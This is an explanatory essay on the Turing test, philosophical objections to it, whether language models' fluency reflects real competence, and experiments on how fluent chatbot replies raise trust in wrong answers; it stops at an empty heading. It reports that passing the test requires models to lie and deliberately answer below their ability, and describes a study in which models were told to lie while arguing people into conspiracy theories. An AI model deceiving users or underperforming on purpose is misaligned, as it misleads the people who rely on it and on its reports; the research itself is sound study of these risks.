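In the 1960s the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that a machine that passes has shown only one skill, playing the imitation game, whereas thinking covers many. He added that it might even play well by some unspecified means other than thinking. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000), a survey of the test's first fifty years, quotes Stevenson's reply that the game would demand "a very large range of other properties". That is true when the interrogator uses the freedom to ask anything, but less so of most of the games that Jones and Bergen observed, where small talk left much of that range untested.

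Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), focused less on what passing would prove than on whether it was a helpful goal for artificial intelligence. They thought it wasn't, and wanted research on narrower abilities, such as vision and making analogies. They questioned the use of an artificial version of human cognition, since human cognition is "not in short supply". This was sensible advice to researchers, but a machine that can stand in for a person does have uses, some of them bad. Bergen mentions people who would like bots to talk strangers into handing over their social security numbers.

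A more common worry is that human judges are easy to fool, as ELIZA's users seemed to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that those users were not looking for a machine, whereas Turing's interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine. It adds that passing requires success over many trials. Jones and Bergen's results support this reply in ELIZA's case but also show its limits, because the same interrogators, who knew to look for a machine, could not pick out the language models and mostly looked for human manners when they tried.

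### French's trick questions

French has an objection of his own, that the test detects human quirks and not intelligence in general. He proposed that the interrogator prepare by asking a sample of people odd questions:

- How good a name would "Flugblogs" be for a computer company, or for air-filled bags that people strap to their feet to cross swamps?
- Is "trubhead" a compliment or an insult?
- Does holding a gulp of Coca-Cola in your mouth feel more like pins and needles in your foot or cold water on your head?

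People's answers show patterns that come from having a human body and a lifetime of human experience. The interrogator would first survey people, then put the same questions to both witnesses and choose as the human the one whose answers came closer to the survey average. French concluded that only a computer that had experienced the world as people do could pass, which would make the test useless for recognising any other form of intelligence.

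That last point does not contradict Turing's claim, because he never said that every intelligent thing would pass. French's prediction has also held up poorly with ordinary interrogators, since language models passed without having bodies or human lives. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's interrogators used, perhaps because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as love or wind on the face. But those interrogators improvised their questions. A prepared list with known average human answers would be a harder test, though a machine that failed it might still be excellent at law or chemistry.

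### The lookup table and the Chinese room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply at each point, and only looks up its next line. It would pass, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar objection in 1956.

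The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from at each turn, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences of messages after 10 turns and 10¹⁵⁰ after 50, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A machine that actually passes must therefore be doing something other than looking replies up. Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. Copeland responds that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world.

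Copeland's reply succeeds against Block's lookup table. It also rules out such a table in today's language models, which have far too few parameters to store one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that excluding the table does not exclude every other way of imitating intelligence without having it. Block is still right that behaviour alone cannot logically guarantee anything about the process behind it, so how strongly behaviour suggests competence is a question of evidence.

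John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, uses a program instead of the table. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with rules for manipulating Chinese characters. He receives written questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce perfect answers. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

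French's answer to Searle's Chinese room was that the rules could never cover every question, such as one about a character drawn in a suggestive shape. This objection is stronger against a list of stored answers than against a program, which can handle inputs that nobody listed. A more common reply is that the person in the room is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole. Philosophers still disagree about whether text alone can give a system understanding. The dispute matters less to someone who only needs correct answers, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers were perfect. A room like that would be competent in Chinese conversation, whatever happened inside it.

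### How a harder test would help

Defenders of the test can say that five minutes of small talk is a poor version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human witness are, and how many separate games the machine plays. Bayes' rule shows why difficulty matters. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being competent. If incompetent machines pass an easy test half as often as competent ones, a pass raises that chance to 67%. If they pass a hard test only a twentieth as often, a pass raises it to 95%.

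Playing more games reduces the role of luck, but asking better questions is more important, because games of small talk test only small talk, however many are played. A lawyer could describe an unusual case, change one fact at a time and ask what follows, much as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet. A system with only a persuasive style would soon contradict itself. Jones and Bergen suggest games lasting an hour or more, expert interrogators, payment for correct choices and practice with feedback. Their 15-minute games were only a small step toward such a test. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate, so expert interrogators would need more than familiarity with these systems.

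Models can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so an expert who receives a flawless answer to a very hard question will suspect a machine. To pass the test, a model therefore has to answer less well than it can. An expert who wants to find out how competent the model is can stop testing whether it seems human and mark its answers instead. Turing described this version of the imitation game, without the second witness, as a viva voce.

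### What the test measures

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place in a conversation without the other person noticing. Their results are good evidence that language models given suitable instructions can do this for 5 to 15 minutes with ordinary people. This matters for jobs that consist of short exchanges, for online friendships and for fraud. It is a real ability, but much narrower than competence in law or medicine, which an interrogator may never ask about.

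Some philosophers think that a machine thinks if people respond to it in the game as a thinking thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this reading and notes that Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Even if that is right about thinking, it can't be right about knowing tenancy law, because a tenant's impression of an answer does not make the answer correct.

The Turing test does not measure values. A machine that refused to lie would fail as soon as an interrogator asked whether it was a machine, and interrogators asked this directly in 19% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego. Passing is therefore no evidence of honesty, though it is not a sign of bad character either, since the interrogator has agreed to play the game and the man in Turing's parlour game also had to deceive.

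Turing listed being kind, being friendly and telling right from wrong among the things people said a machine could never do. An interrogator can ask about all three, and the machine does well if it answers as a person plausibly would. Its score does not depend on whether it would act as its answers suggest. The human witness's character does not matter either, since a con artist would still count as human.

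## How well does fluency track what current models can do?

Current language models write fluently about almost anything, and in parts of mathematics they now solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. But a model's fluency is still a poor guide to whether a given answer is right. The results of 2026 refute the strongest version of the sceptics' long-standing argument that a system trained on text masters wording and little else, though parts of that argument still hold.

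### The octopus argument

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known sceptical case in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that castaway's place.

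The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining castaway describes a catapult for coconuts, it can get by with praise, because praise has followed such messages before. But when a bear attacks and the castaway, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They concluded that a system given only the forms cannot learn the meanings. *Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as one of several arguments that grant models form but not function.

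The octopus argument includes a claim about meaning and a prediction that the imitation will fail when something new comes up. A current model can give sensible advice about bears, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because the web is full of such advice, whereas the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. Problems that nobody had solved before are a better test of the prediction.

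The claim about meaning is harder to test, and like Searle's Chinese room, it concerns understanding more than results. It also applies only to systems trained on form alone. One of Bender and Koller's examples was a model trained on Java code without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Developers now train models on code that has to pass tests, which provides some of what the Java model lacked, so for programs, at least, these models learn from more than form.

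### Imitating how experts sound

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows exactly how a diagnosis usually sounds. He thinks language models are in that position. His group calls it "epistemia" when an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge.

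The group asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar verdicts, but their justifications reflected patterns of wording, while people considered outside facts, past events and their own experience. The justifications did differ, but this is weaker evidence about how the models arrived at the ratings, since neither people nor models always describe accurately how they reached a judgement.

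Quattrociocchi also holds that a model cannot check its output against the world, which is true of a model that only writes text. But a model with a web browser can look up a headline, and one connected to a proof checker can test its proof. The worry remains for a patient reading a chatbot's diagnosis, because it may sound the same whether or not the chatbot looked anything up.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) compare models to human intuition on a larger scale, which is fast and persuasive but cannot correct itself and is reliable only in familiar situations. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it implies a testable claim that models cannot cope with novelty. Mathematical results from 2026 contradict that claim.

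### Conversation in a shared world

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people struggling with a photocopier's built-in help system. The machine could register only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and missed the remarks and puzzled looks they used to work out together what was happening. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) argues that this kind of gap has persisted through every change in technology. People make themselves understood to one another as they go along, using whatever comes up in the open world they share. She holds that no digital input can capture this ability.

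None of this prevents a model from proving theorems, and Suchman says explicitly that she does not mean to diminish what computers can do. Definitions fix the meaning of a theorem's terms in advance, but a tenant who types "my landlord says I have to go" could be describing different situations. The landlord may have sent a court order or only told the tenant to leave. An adviser in the room might see the letter in the tenant's hand. A model can ask for details, and some models accept photographs, so how much a model misses will vary from job to job. Suchman's argument is about a difference in principle and does not predict how often a model's advice will be wrong.

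### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step, so good prose makes no difference to the result. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released Lean-checked proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

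The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, both use every product that takes one entry from each row and column, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts some. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids listing them and takes at most a fixed power of the number of rows in steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

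*VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. With logarithms to base 2, nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), while the exponent in Anthropic's bound is log *n* multiplied by c(log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed *k*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. An earlier OpenAI paper had proved a bound only slightly above *n*². According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw the result as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, which remains open.

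Fluent writing cannot explain this result. The models could not have copied the proof, because none existed, and Lean rejects any argument with a gap, however well it reads. Lean can filter out bad attempts, but a model still has to come up with a good one, and random guessing would never produce a proof this long.

Another result contradicted an assumption that much research relied on. The exponential-time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive constant *c*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes how OpenAI disproved it, again with a Lean proof, by giving an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. A system that only imitated how experts talk would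 more likely have repeated the assumption.

These successes don't mean that a model will solve the next problem. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it had given its model. That is a remarkable number, but most attempts failed. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject because a computer can check the work, both in training and afterwards, whereas tenancy law has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean.

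### Good proofs, badly written

One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, calls the paper "so horribly written that it’s impossible to read it without AI help". She found many of its citations irrelevant and had to ask a model to piece together claims scattered through the text. Yet the proof had passed Lean, so an editor who judged the paper by its prose might have rejected a verified proof.

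Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, note that human mathematicians also write messy first versions of proofs. They suggest that Anthropic's Claude may be weaker than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing up proofs. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, ranking the two models by their prose would give the wrong order for proving ability.

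### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of the language, such as knowing to write "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. They call inferring functional competence from formal competence the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy.

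Their evidence for the distinction comes from brain scans. A network of areas, usually on the left side of the brain, responds reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences. It does not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or consider someone else's state of mind. Logic and mathematics engage a different network, even when the problem is put in words.

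Evidence from brain damage also suggests that language and thought are separable. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all language, yet some can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. This is the reverse of what sceptics suspect in chatbots, which is language without thought. Semantic dementia is a closer parallel, because patients can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. They struggle even when tested with pictures instead of words.

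The evidence is strong for people, but a program need not be organised like a brain, so Mahowald and colleagues also reviewed how models performed. On one test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, a model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86%, while people scored 89%. Functional results were much less consistent. GPT-3, for instance, could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three-digit ones.

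Those functional results are now out of date. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Fortnow looks back at a 2022 article in which he wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and that an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs was a distant dream. He admits that he did not imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better than the scores. Mahowald and colleagues thought functional competence was possible but expected it to require more than predicting words, and they saw developers turning to specialised training and outside tools. Much of the later progress did come from training on problems with checkable answers and from work with programs such as Lean.

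They also suspected that models would benefit from separate machinery for formal and functional competence, as in the brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether models already have this separation, since those without it might need new designs or training. Either way, functional competence has improved enormously. It is no longer low on all tasks, but it still varies much more than the quality of the models' prose.

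### Why a good average is not enough

That unevenness is easy to miss in an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 600 legal questions in equally good prose, 500 of them common and 100 unusual:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 common | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 unusual | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% |

A user who knows the model's overall record will be 90% confident in every answer. That confidence is slightly too low for the common questions and far too high for the unusual ones, which produce 50 of the 60 errors. The prose doesn't help the user tell which kind of question they have asked. People may also save their unusual questions for the chatbot because the common ones are easy to look up, in which case the model will be right less often for them than its average suggests.

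### What people infer from one correct answer

Users rarely know a model's record, so they try a few questions and extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this extrapolation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles.

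For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to the first didn't change how people expected it to do on the second. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, had little effect on whether people expected the model to manage arithmetic. When people did generalise, the pattern was predictable enough for a small language model to learn. This smaller model predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

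Sensible extrapolation can still go wrong when a model's skills don't go together the way a person's do. In one of the paper's examples, a first model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination no human student would have. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic questions, but trusts the second with all three subjects. If the questions are split equally among the subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong and the first gets none wrong, although the second can do everything the first can.

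Meta's Llama 2 model correctly answered a question about household spending, which made people more confident that it could work out a string of small sums, but it got the sums wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 ranked first, with 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when one wrong answer counted as much as 99 right ones, because people had become overconfident about it. The second result is fragile because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and relied on predicted beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions.

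All eight models are now obsolete, and newer ones can do these sums. The study also didn't vary how well the answers were written, so it is evidence about extrapolation, not style. Its lasting point is that a more accurate model can still mislead its users more if they can't tell where its abilities stop. The authors expected people's habits to change as they learned more about models.

### Better evidence than smoothness

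Models have failed follow-up questions that change a detail, like those Turing's examiner asked. Mahowald and colleagues describe a dispute over whether models could work out what other people believe. In the standard puzzle, someone moves an object while another person is away, and the model has to say where the absent person will look for it. Some researchers announced that models had mastered such puzzles. When others added a detail, such as someone telling the absent person about the move, the models' scores fell below chance. This showed that their original answers had only looked like reasoning.

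A tenant can do the same with the question about notice for a rent increase, or reword it in a new conversation. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a mistake. Answers to several varied questions are better evidence of what a model can do than one impressive reply, which may only match something in the training text.

Answers that someone can check without trusting the model are even better evidence of what it can do. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomial equations. Other mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculation, even though it was hard to find. Code that passes tests the user wrote is good evidence for the same reason.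 A list of references helps only if the user opens them, since a model can cite a source that does not support its claim.

Every check also has limits. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. A tenant who finds the quoted section in the statute still has to check whether it applies to their kind of lease.

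## How much does fluent conversation raise trust in wrong answers?

Checking an answer takes effort, and people often judge a chatbot's reply just by reading it. In several experiments, a longer explanation or a more conversational style made people trust answers more without making the answers better. The effects vary in size, though, and some researchers found none.

### The calibration gap

A model's probabilities can be used to measure its confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the measure is the probability the model gives to the option it picks. On a question with a short written answer, researchers can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true". Chatbots don't normally display these numbers, so users have to guess how confident the model is from its wording.

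Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations. Some saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Few participants had the specialist knowledge for the multiple-choice questions, so most had to rely mostly on the explanations.

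The calibration gap is the difference between how confident people are in a model's answers and how confident the model is. In the paper's illustration, a model gives its answer a 46% probability of being right, while a person who reads the explanation is 95% sure it is right, a gap of 49 percentage points.

Over many questions, what matters is how far each kind of confidence is from the truth. Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

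ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

In an invented example, a reader rates her confidence in 100 answers. She is 90% confident in each of 80 answers, of which 48 (60%) are right, and 50% confident in each of the other 20, of which 8 (40%) are right. She is overconfident by 30 points on the first group and 10 points on the second, so her average error is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. If the model's own confidence is off by 6 points on the same answers, the calibration gap, which is the difference between the two errors, is 20 points.

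With ordinary explanations, people's error was much larger than the model's for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were also overconfident on these questions, but less so.

This overconfidence would be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Current models would do much better, so the same high confidence would be closer to their actual accuracy.

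### The discrimination gap

Someone whose confidence in every answer equals the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does.

The measure is called the AUC, for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Here is a small invented example with four answers:

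| Answer | Right? | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| B | Yes | 45% | 80% |
| C | No | 50% | 95% |
| D | No | 15% | 75% |

There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one (A with C, A with D, B with C, B with D). The model gives the right answer the higher score in three of them, all but B with C, so its AUC is 0.75. The reader does so in two, for an AUC of 0.5. The discrimination gap is the difference, 0.25.

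The real figures were close to these. The models' AUCs were 0.75 for both sets of multiple-choice answers and 0.78 for trivia, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. This result should remain valid for longer than the overconfidence result, because an AUC does not depend directly on how many of the answers are right.

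### Why longer explanations raised confidence

Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations shown to 179 of the participants. Each explanation was worded as not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and came in one of three lengths. Some were just one sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

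People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The evidence for both differences was strong, meaning a Bayes factor above 10. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference versus no difference, was over 100 for short explanations against none and 25 for long against short. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

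This may be because the model first picked an answer and was then asked to explain it, so a wrong choice got a full paragraph of support just as a right one did. The model could also produce doubts when told to sound unsure. In one case, it correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity, but added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

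Processing fluency, or how easy something is to take in, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a hundred words take more work to read than nine. Readers probably treated detail as a sign of knowledge, as they might reasonably do when a person gives the answer.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Participants were less confident in "not sure" answers than in "somewhat sure" ones, and less confident in those than in "sure" ones, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. So a chatbot might close both gaps by sounding only as sure as its probabilities warrant.

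Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a chatbot by setting two cut-offs for the model's confidence in an answer. The chatbot should say "not sure" below the first, "somewhat sure" between them, and "sure" above the second. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording a participant had seen happened to follow this rule. If the lower cut-off were 50%, for example, they would keep a rating of an answer with 40% confidence only if the participant had seen it with "not sure".

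In the ratings that remained, the calibration gap was much smaller and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently followed the rule. The method also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether its answer is right. If a model had high confidence in a false answer, the wording would still sound certain and mislead people.

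Judging better when to trust the model did not lead participants to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Even when participants learned that an answer was doubtful, they had only their own knowledge to help them find the right one.

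### When eloquence makes up for errors

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and still given the eloquent system a good rating. Suppose that on a seven-point scale a curt, correct answer gets 5, errors lower the rating by one point, and eloquence raises it by one. An eloquent, incorrect answer then also gets 5. The ratings would also be equal if users cared about neither errors nor eloquence. The right remedy depends on the explanation, because pointing out errors helps people who miss them but not people who see and forgive them. Equal ratings can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect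 a modest difference.

An online experiment on customer service found that people were more satisfied with a chatbot that seemed human to them, and that its made-up answers reduced their satisfaction less. Higher satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean they believed those answers, since a customer can enjoy a conversation and still doubt what the chatbot said about a refund.

### False health advice from a chatty assistant

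Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State tested whether a conversational style makes false health information more believable. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State's news service in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with incorrect information in either a more or a less conversational style. The participants then rated how credible it was.

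People who got the highly conversational replies found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry reports the direction of the difference but not its size. A higher rating also does not mean that most people believed the claim, since moving from "certainly false" to "probably false" would raise the rating too.

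Liao and Sundar explain the result with what they call the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines lack the human touch, in particular intuition and the ability to make subjective judgements. People who apply it are wary of a machine's advice on anything personal. Sundar suggests that a conversational reply weakens this assumption because it is so specific to the user's question that it seems tailored to them.

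People also use an opposite shortcut, called the machine heuristic, which is the belief that machines are more objective than people because they have no feelings or personal interests. A chatty health assistant may benefit from both shortcuts if users stop seeing it as cold but still see it as impartial.

Neither belief has much to do with whether ginger cures cancer. A machine without any intuition could still report the medical evidence correctly, so a user who drops the negative heuristic is not necessarily making a mistake. But general wariness may have been the only thing that kept some users from believing wrong answers, and a change of tone was enough to weaken it.

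### Warnings and checks

Liao and Sundar also tested possible remedies. One group of participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Another had to click a verification button, which let them see whether there was evidence behind the reply, before they could continue. A third could click the button if they wanted to, and a fourth had no way of checking.

The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. This makes sense because a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to its right and wrong answers, so it gives users no reason to doubt one claim more than another. But checking the ginger claim gives them evidence about that claim.

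The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option, so the option did not protect the rest. Those who chose to click may also have already been more sceptical. And since the assistant's information was always false, anything that lowered trust looked like an improvement. A good tool should lower trust only in false answers, and testing for that requires true answers as well.

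*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment in which 419 people read genuine text and text containing minor or major hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a language model. A warning about hallucinations lowered people's accuracy ratings for both kinds of false text but did not significantly change their ratings for the genuine text. People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" more often, but they "liked" and shared about as much as those who did not see it.

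Researchers in Germany tested a disclaimer on a chatbot that gave correct information. They asked 508 adults to imagine a friend wanting advice on buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation on the subject between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half the participants also saw a statement that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

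The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. The effect sizes (Cohen's *f*) were 0.07 and 0.06, which for two groups of equal size are differences of about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any effect below an *f* of 0.15. People rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but that effect was also below the threshold.

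Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about it afterwards, but leaving them out did not change the results much. The researchers also thought the wording might have been too general. They had kept it general to match the disclaimers on real chatbots.

The sunscreen information was true, so people who ignored the disclaimer came to no harm, and the warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* did not lower belief in true text either. The results conflict only on false information, where a warning helped in one experiment and an icon did not in the other. This may be because a warning about made-up statements prompts people to look for errors, while a small icon is easy to overlook. But looking for errors helps only readers who can recognise them, and a patient who knows nothing about a drug will not notice that the dose is wrong.

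In another study, people relied too much on a chatbot even though they could choose to look facts up. Those who consulted other AI systems gave more accurate answers, but those who used an ordinary web search did not. Because people chose how to check, the difference may come from the people rather than the method. The result still suggests that a search box beside the chat window would not be enough to prevent overreliance.

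### Being argued into a false belief

Most of these experiments used short exchanges or text that participants only read. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied live arguments. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

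The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People the model had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than did people it had argued out of one, and they reported more trust in AI.

Costello and colleagues did not vary the models' fluency, so their experiments cannot show how much of the persuasion came from style. Earlier research attributes models' persuasiveness to their ability to produce a lot of relevant evidence. That fits the effect of long explanations, because a model free to invent evidence can supply as much for a false claim as for a true one.

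Arguing against the conspiracy theories did produce more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for them. It also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for the theories had little effect on the posts. A later correction could undo the damage. Two other remedies, unlike warnings and checks, require nothing from the user. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

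### Experiments that point the other way

A humanlike manner does not always increase trust. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, varied how humanlike a chatbot's language was and whether it expressed uncertainty. Among 606 participants, neither significantly affected trust.

The finding on uncertainty seems to contradict that of Steyvers and colleagues. This may be partly because Steyvers's participants rated dozens of answers in a row and saw all the different wordings, so a change from "sure" to "not sure" was easy to notice. They also gave a probability for each answer, and a single "not sure" can lower confidence in one answer without changing anyone's opinion of the chatbot. Ordinary users mostly see one style, so they may be less sensitive to such wording than the experiment suggests.

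Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found the opposite effect in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Their participants took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot, and those with a polite chatbot were less likely to fall for its false information. Politeness, chattiness and eloquence may therefore have different effects, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

Clearer writing does not always raise trust. In an experiment that compared text by people with text by a language model, readers found the model's text clearer and more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy. The interface in which the text appeared did not affect how credible they found it.

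In a second sunscreen experiment, with 1,059 adults, the German researchers expected people to trust a chatbot more than a scientist because it would seem more objective. Participants read equivalent information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They rated the credibility of the information 5.38 when it came from the scientist and 4.96 when it came from the chatbot. They also rated the scientist as more objective, contrary to the machine heuristic.

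The same experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that a conversational format raises trust. Half of the participants saw the information appear message by message, with typing indicators, and the other half saw it all at once under headings. Those who saw the messages rated the source as more objective and trustworthy and the information as more credible, although the researchers had predicted that the chat format would make the source seem less objective. The format raised trust in both the scientist and the chatbot, so the effect doesn't require people to mistake a machine for a person. The information was accurate, though, and participants watched a conversation instead of having one.

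### Distrusting AI but believing the answer

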